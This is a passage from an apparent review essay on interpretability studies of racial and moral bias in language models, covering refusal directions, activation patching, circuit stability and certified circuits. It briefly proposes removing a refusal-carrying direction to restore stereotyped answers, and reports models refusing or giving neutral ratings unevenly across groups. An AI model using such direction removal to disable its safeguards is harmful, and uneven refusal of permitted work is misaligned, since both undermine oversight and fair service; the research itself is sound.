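A more basic objection is that a model may not be showing racial bias if it reads "black" as a colour. English often associates the colour black with bad things, and the score barely changed when the prompt said that only colours were meant. Sun and colleagues reply that they count an association as bias if someone could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for judging output, since a reader who sees "black" next to "guilty" doesn't know how the model represented the word. But an association with a colour isn't evidence about how the model treats Black people, and résumés rarely contain the word "black" in either sense.

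Researchers could test the missing step because they already know how to find one safeguard, refusal, inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions to the activations generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise answer, with the strongest effect in Llama models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found several distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused.

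If Sun and colleagues are right, inserting race activations should also shift the model's activations along whichever direction carries the safeguard. Removing that direction should then bring the stereotyped answers back, and race should still be readable from the activations. However, the safeguard in their task may not be refusal, because the aligned 70B model still answered when given names but assigned the words differently.

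Studies of refusal show that mentioning a group can change whether a model answers. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports different refusal rates when the same request names different groups. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) identifies 706 prompts that models completed for users with some stated identities and refused for others, though some of these differences could be random.

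*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious form of refusal, in which a model declines to assess a person by giving a neutral number. The model had to judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from, using another participant's report, and to state how reliable that reporter was. A reliability of 0.5 means the report carries no information. One configuration, a smaller GPT-5.6 model with high reasoning effort, gave exactly 0.5 to 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it did assess reporters, it rated the Black ones slightly more reliable, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. Claude Opus 5 never declined to assess a reporter.

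Particular words seemed to trigger the refusals. The OpenAI models' explanations for declining often mentioned race when the description was "Black" in English or "afrodescendiente" in Spanish, but never when it was "negro", the ordinary Spanish word for Black. If a safeguard responds to vocabulary, a model's internal representation of race may not be enough to trigger it. However, this evidence comes only from the models' own explanations, and Arnold and colleagues found that the same explanation could accompany a reliability anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The models are also closed, so no one outside the companies can compare them with their base versions.

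Aligned models often give biased output even when a prompt names a group clearly. *Redirected, Not Removed* asked seven aligned models which of two named groups should receive authority or resources. They refused 16.1% of the time and chose the stereotyped option in 98% of the remaining cases. The groups included castes such as Brahmin and Chamar, whose names have no everyday second meaning, so ambiguity can't explain the result. Aligned models in the study by Bai and colleagues also followed gender stereotypes with names as clear as Julia and Ben.

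Some independent evidence supports ambiguity as part of the explanation. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models the word association test with and without reasoning before the answer. Reasoning reduced the bias score from 0.59 to 0.18 in Claude and from 0.41 to 0.13 in OpenAI's models, but had little effect in Gemini and none in Llama. It reduced bias most for race and guilt and least for skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have common meanings unrelated to people. Perhaps reasoning helps a model identify that a question is about a social group, but less often when the words are ambiguous. However, stereotypes about race and guilt are also better known, so alignment training may have covered them better.

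### Why adding and removing race information can both reduce bias

Karvonen and Marks closed racial gaps in hiring by removing information along a race direction, while Sun and colleagues reduced a stereotype by adding it. The original biases ran in opposite directions, since the hiring gaps favoured Black applicants and the answers in the association task linked "black" with bad things. If registering race pushes an aligned model's answers in favour of Black people, then removing race information would eliminate the advantage in hiring, and adding it would counteract the negative association. Both edits would therefore move the answers closer to neutral.

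Other results fit this account. When prompts used names, the aligned Llama 3 70B moved past 50% in favour of Black people. In Nguyen and Tan's admissions task, Gemma 2B favoured White applicants when only a name suggested race and strongly favoured Black applicants when the prompt stated it. Wang and colleagues changed an applicant's stated race from White to Black in Olmo-3-32B's prompt and measured, at each layer, how far the change moved the activation towards choosing that applicant. Alignment made almost no difference to this effect in early layers, but by the last layer it had shifted the effect by 0.44 in the Black applicant's favour.

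The account doesn't hold in every case. When Ahsan and Wallace increased the activation of a feature associated with Black patients, Gemma 2 classified many more patients as at risk of becoming belligerent. The feature may have represented more than race, but the result is a reason not to treat injecting race information as a general remedy.

The task, the ambiguity of the words and the choice of model could each still explain part of the difference. A résumé contains qualifications that can decide the answer once race is removed, while an association prompt contains almost nothing else. Names also lack the ambiguity of racial words that can refer to colours. One study intervened on Llama 3 8B, and the other on Gemma and Mistral models with at least 12 billion parameters.

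An experiment could separate these explanations by running both tasks on the base and aligned versions of all these models. The researchers would add race information, remove it, or make a random edit of the same size, then record which group each edit favours and how far the score is from neutral. The association task would use both names and bare colour words.

- If registering race generally favours Black people in aligned models, adding it should move both tasks in that direction and removing it should move both back. The same edits should do little in the base models.
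- If ambiguity is what matters, adding race information should change the answers for "black" and "white" but hardly affect those for names, which already carry it.
- If the task matters, the same edit to the same names should help Black people in one task and harm them in the other, within a single model.
- If the choice of model matters, the same edit should have different effects on different models even when the task and the words are the same.

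### Removing a moral bias with the pretrained model's activations

With two versions of a model, researchers can also patch activations from one into the other. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this to study the Knobe effect, a bias unrelated to social groups. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful, even when the person responsible cared equally little about it. The researchers gave models 40 scenarios with harmful side effects and 40 with helpful ones, and asked them to rate intention from 0 to 10. They measured the bias as the average rating for harmful effects minus the average for helpful ones, which was 3.15 in a comparable human study with 22 participants.

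They then ran each scenario through both versions, replaced the aligned model's residual stream at one layer with the pretrained model's, and let the aligned model's later layers complete the answer. They tried every layer separately, and the table gives the result for the layer that reduced the bias most. The scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, are for a replacement at a central layer where the bias was also low.

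| Model | Bias: pretrained | Bias: aligned | Bias: patched | MMLU: pretrained | MMLU: aligned | MMLU: patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 63.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 | 59.5% | 53.4% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.7% |

The bias is much larger after alignment in all three families, which is strong evidence that it comes mainly from the later training. Raimondi and colleagues also conclude that the bias is localised in a specific set of layers, and call the patch surgical, but their method doesn't support this. The residual stream is a running sum, so replacing all of it at layer 15 discards everything that the aligned model's first 15 layers have added. The patched model is therefore the lower part of the pretrained model joined to the upper part of the aligned one. In each family, its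 MMLU scores are much closer to the pretrained model's than to the aligned model's, so the patch seems to undo much of the alignment training along with the bias.

A bias of zero is also ambiguous, because a model that gave every scenario a 5 would score zero. Raimondi and colleagues report only the difference between the ratings after patching. Choosing the best of several dozen layers also makes a value near zero more likely.

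A narrower version of this patch would be a good test of Sun and colleagues' explanation. On an association prompt, a researcher could replace the aligned Llama model's activations at only the words "black" and "white" with the base model's activations from the same prompt. If alignment increases stereotyping because the model fails to represent race at these words, the patch should reduce the stereotyping. If the stereotyping stays as strong, the change must be in how the aligned model processes the words later. Studies of individual edges couldn't settle this as easily, because fine-tuning can change which edges matter most even when the bias stays the same.

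## Tests of the explanation methods themselves

Suppose a researcher reports that a circuit of 30 edges produces the larger outcome gap in c2. Even if ablating the circuit closes the gap, the explanation can fail in several ways:

- A different circuit may reproduce the gap equally well.
- The same search on another sample of résumés may select other edges.
- The same search with other reasonable settings may also select other edges.
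- The circuit may not account for the gap with another job or company description.
- The ablation may have changed the decisions by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

Methods can also produce an explanation when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper gives a similar example in which researchers replaced the weights of BERT, an early language model, with random numbers. A probe could still predict to some extent whether a film review was positive. Even random weights give different words different activations, so the probe may only have detected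 which words the review contained.

The paper also notes that sparse autoencoders find features that look meaningful in networks with random weights. A feature that is active on "African American" could therefore exist in a model that has learned nothing about race. Researchers can check for this by running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model, as Vig and colleagues did with GPT-2. Control tasks for probes serve a similar purpose.

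### Circuits from resampled prompts

A circuit found from a sample of prompts is an estimate. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much such estimates vary. They tested GPT-2 Small and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks with clear right answers: completing a sentence with the correct one of two names, choosing a verb form that agrees with a noun, and completing a range of years with a later year.

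They first patched single edges exactly in GPT-2 Small, one prompt at a time, and calculated each edge's coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation of the edge's effect across prompts / size of its average effect

The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, was often around 0.5, so an edge with an average effect of 0.2 would typically vary by about 0.1 from prompt to prompt. With edge attribution patching, the fast approximation used to find the bias circuits described earlier, the CV often exceeded 1. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, and with a CV of 1, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10%. But if the 30th and 31st edges in a ranking differ by only 2%, noise still determines which of them enters a 30-edge circuit.

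To compare whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the Jaccard index:

J = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in at least one of them

Two circuits of 30 edges that share 20 contain 40 different edges between them, so J is 20/40, or 0.5. If they share 26, J is 26/34, or 0.76. They need to share at least 27 to pass 0.8, since 27/33 is 0.82.

The researchers drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They then repeated the circuit search on each new dataset. The Jaccard index averaged 0.561 across models and tasks, compared with 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts instead. The paraphrasing average leaves out the verb task, where circuits were relatively stable. For the five combinations of model and task with results in both experiments, the resampling average is 0.43.

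Some of this instability may not come from sampling. Fresh datasets from the same prompt generators gave an average of 0.790, although fresh samples should vary about as much as resampled ones. On the name task, circuits for Llama-3.2-1B also disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the resampling experiment, compared with 15% in the experiment with fresh datasets. The two experiments probably differed in something besides the sampling method, such as the size or source of the original data.

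Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only one of the eight combinations in their own resampling results, GPT-2 Small on the verb task, met this standard.

These results come from grammar, name and number tasks in small models, so applying them to bias is an inference. Circuits for bias could well be less stable, because a group signal usually changes the answer much less than other differences between prompts do. But a bias that depends on one very common word might have a very stable circuit.

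### Search settings and faithfulness scores

Méloux and colleagues also varied the settings while keeping the data the same. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, they compared the circuits from seven configurations with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. One configuration differed from the one that produced the median circuit in two settings: how an edge's scores were combined across prompts, and what replaced the original activations. Its circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.086 with the median circuit.

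That number is low partly because the circuits differ in size. The median circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10, so the index could be at most 10/28, or 0.36. An index of 0.086 means they shared three edges. When only the replacement activations differed, the search found 16 edges, and the index of 0.571 implies all 16 were in the median circuit. A low Jaccard index can therefore mean either a different circuit or a smaller version of the same one.

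In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven analysis choices at once for the name task in GPT-2 Small, to test whether two competent analysts would give the same explanation in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. Differences in circuit size can also lower the index. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and a 10-edge circuit wholly contained in a 200-edge one would have an index of 0.05.

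Mahale's results on location are more worrying. In about 48% of the circuits the behaviour was mainly in early layers, and in 44% it was mainly in late ones. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still differed on whether it was early, middle or late, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches evidently find something real, but an analyst who chose other defensible settings could reach the opposite conclusion about where it is.

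A circuit's faithfulness score usually measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the score of a well-known circuit for predicting names depended on whether researchers ablated components or edges, and on what they replaced the original activations with. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below zero.

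In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect. If a circuit includes one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, many evaluations also keep the other 99. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Prama and colleagues kept only the selected edges when they tested their 30-edge circuits, so this problem did not inflate their recovery rates.

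### Two circuits for the same behaviour

Even with unlimited data and an agreed method, researchers might find more than one circuit that reproduces the same behavior. Suppose two attention heads both detect names associated with group B, and the model rejects an applicant if either head is active. A circuit containing only the first head reproduces every decision, and so does a circuit containing only the second. The two circuits share no edges, so their Jaccard index is zero. Ablating either head alone changes no decisions, so a researcher could also conclude that neither matters.

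This problem, in which the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well, is called non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated it in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were more than 500 ways to interpret the logical steps that a circuit's units performed. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

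The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the network's hidden layers increased from two units to five. But training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, and language models learn many tasks. The toy networks therefore don't show how many explanations a language model's bias would have. The later resampling study doesn't show this either, because circuits can also vary due to limited data or errors in the approximation.

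Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique if it is useful. Someone who only wants to close a gap may not need to know which of several circuits is right, as long as the fix is reliable. Uniqueness matters more for explaining why the gap depends on context. If something in c1 suppresses the first head and leaves the second active, the explanation based on the first head predicts no gap in c1, while the one based on the second predicts a gap. Both fit c2 perfectly, so only an experiment in c1 can distinguish them.

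### Edits that work through an inactive pathway

An edit can have the expected effect on the output without touching the mechanism that normally produces it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

An input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Only unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 contains the same information but has no connection to the output, and unit 2 is always zero.

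If we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation for 5 only along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. This is the output for an input of 5, even though unit 3 still has the value 1. Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone would not have changed the output. Patching along the combined direction uses the information in unit 1 to set the value of unit 2, which changes the output.

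In a hiring model, one unit could encode race in a way that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use. Changing another unit could change the decision, even though that unit never varies with the applicant's name. A search for a subspace that flips decisions might combine the two, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern on the name task in GPT-2 Small, using distributed alignment search, the method that Nguyen and Tan later applied to race. Patching along one direction inside an MLP block reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. The block has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the block's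 entire hidden activation slightly strengthened the preference.

A direction in the residual stream did much better on a similar test. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so the model came to prefer the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after the researchers removed the part of the direction that the relevant later heads do not read. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because every update at that token passes through it.

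Nguyen and Tan's race subspaces have the width of Gemma's residual stream, so they may be less vulnerable than a subspace inside an MLP block. Their weak transfer to new prompts is still a reason for doubt. Directions calculated from group averages, such as Karvonen and Marks's, should be safer. In the toy network, the averages for two sets of inputs never differ on unit 2, so their difference cannot activate it. However, Karvonen and Marks also rescaled their directions, which can weaken this protection.

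In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that the test would reject unit 3, the genuine pathway in the toy network. When they keep only the part of unit 3's direction that can affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

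This objection depends on the length of the shortened direction. Rescaling that direction to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' formula for patching requires, makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects that output. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

In GPT-2, patching the suspect direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that a large shift in preference is meaningful even if one component cannot change the answer alone. They found the same pattern with facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, where the edits often changed the answer.

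### Is there a stable core?

Circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by finding 75 circuits in five models for a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of tokens. They used common tokens to find some circuits and rare tokens to find others. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with one kind of token generally also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

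Their tests can detect a real difference. When the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the circuits for the two rules differed in both their edges and what they did. A researcher who finds different circuits in contexts c1 and c2 should therefore try each circuit on the other context's prompts before concluding that the model makes the decisions differently.

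Mahale found no such agreement in function. Agreement across pairs of circuits was only 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two studies may be compatible, since Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method on different data, while Mahale mostly varied the method. Mahale's smallest circuits also agreed least, perhaps because 10 edges are too few to do the task.

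Other results also suggest that explanations share a common core. When Méloux and colleagues (2026) varied several settings together on the year task, 330 circuits together contained only 464 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges, and a handful of edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which features contribute to a probe's reading on 100 prompts. The most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, although much of the rest varied.

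Averages over many parts may be even more stable. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes circuits for toxic text and sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B, found from two different samples. The edges had Jaccard indices of 0.77 and 0.58, but the steering directions calculated from the circuits had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means identical, and their effect on the model's behaviour hardly changed. Although the comparison used only two samples, it suggests that a direction for race or gender could be reliable even where a list of edges is not.

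### How certified circuits work

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and guarantee a form of stability. Their procedure can use any method of finding circuits:

1. Delete each prompt in the dataset at random with probability p.
2. Run the search on the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000) and count how often the search selects each edge.
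4. Keep an edge if a statistical test shows that its selection rate is above a threshold τ, such as 90%. Exclude it if its rate of being left out is above τ. Otherwise make no decision, which also keeps it out of the circuit.

The guarantee comes from the deletions. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r prompts. The chance that a run deletes all the affected prompts is pʳ, and in those runs the change makes no difference. An edge's selection rate can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If it was above τ, the search still selects it in a majority of runs as long as

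τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

The largest whole number r that satisfies this is log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, r is 9. Since 0.95⁹ is 0.63, nine changes can lower the selection rate by at most 37 percentage points, so a rate above 90% stays above 53%.

With these settings, the certified circuit for the name task in GPT-2 Small used 58% fewer edges than the ordinary one and still answered every test prompt correctly. It contained about 13% of the model's edges (about 4,200), so a stable circuit can still be large. On a harder version of the task with distracting clauses, the best certified circuit was right 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the best ordinary one.

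Anani and colleagues prove that a majority of runs would still select each certified edge, which is weaker than their claim that the circuit stays the same. After nine changes, the share of runs that select an edge could fall from 91% to 60%, and the procedure would then drop it. Other edges could rise above the threshold and join the circuit.

For some tasks, the researchers had only 100 prompts and deleted 99% of them in each run, which let them certify stability against up to 59 changes. This left one prompt per run on average and none in more than a third of runs. An edge could be selected in 90% of runs only if the search selected it even when no prompts remained, so these large guarantees may have little to do with the task.

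The certificate also applies to only one search method with fixed settings. It does not rule out the disagreements that Mahale found, and a method with a consistent error would produce the same wrong edges every time. The certificate does not cover a change of context either. Adding a company description to a hiring task changes every prompt far more than the certificate allows.

### Checks in the bias studies

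Nguyen and Tan, Prama and colleagues, and Adiga and colleagues compared their edits with random ones. Karvonen and Marks report no such control, and neither do Sun and colleagues, so disruption unrelated to race could explain some of the improvement in those two studies.

The results of Chandna and colleagues, Nguyen and Tan, and Shan and Mueller changed under a second prompt format, while Karvonen and Marks's edit held up better. A result from a single format could easily be specific to that format.

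Repeating the analysis on a second sample of the same kind of prompt appears to be the rarest check. Chandna and colleagues measured overlap between different wordings and, like Prama and colleagues, between models before and after fine-tuning. Without the overlap between two samples of the same kind of prompt in the same model, it is hard to know how much of the change came from the wording or the fine-tuning.

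Comparing c1 with c2 requires the same baseline. Suppose the circuits for the two contexts have a Jaccard index of 0.5. If the circuits from two samples of c1 alone have an index of 0.55, the model may use the same edges in both contexts. If the circuits from two samples within either context have an index of 0.9, the model probably uses different edges in the two contexts, and the researcher can test whether those edges explain the gap.
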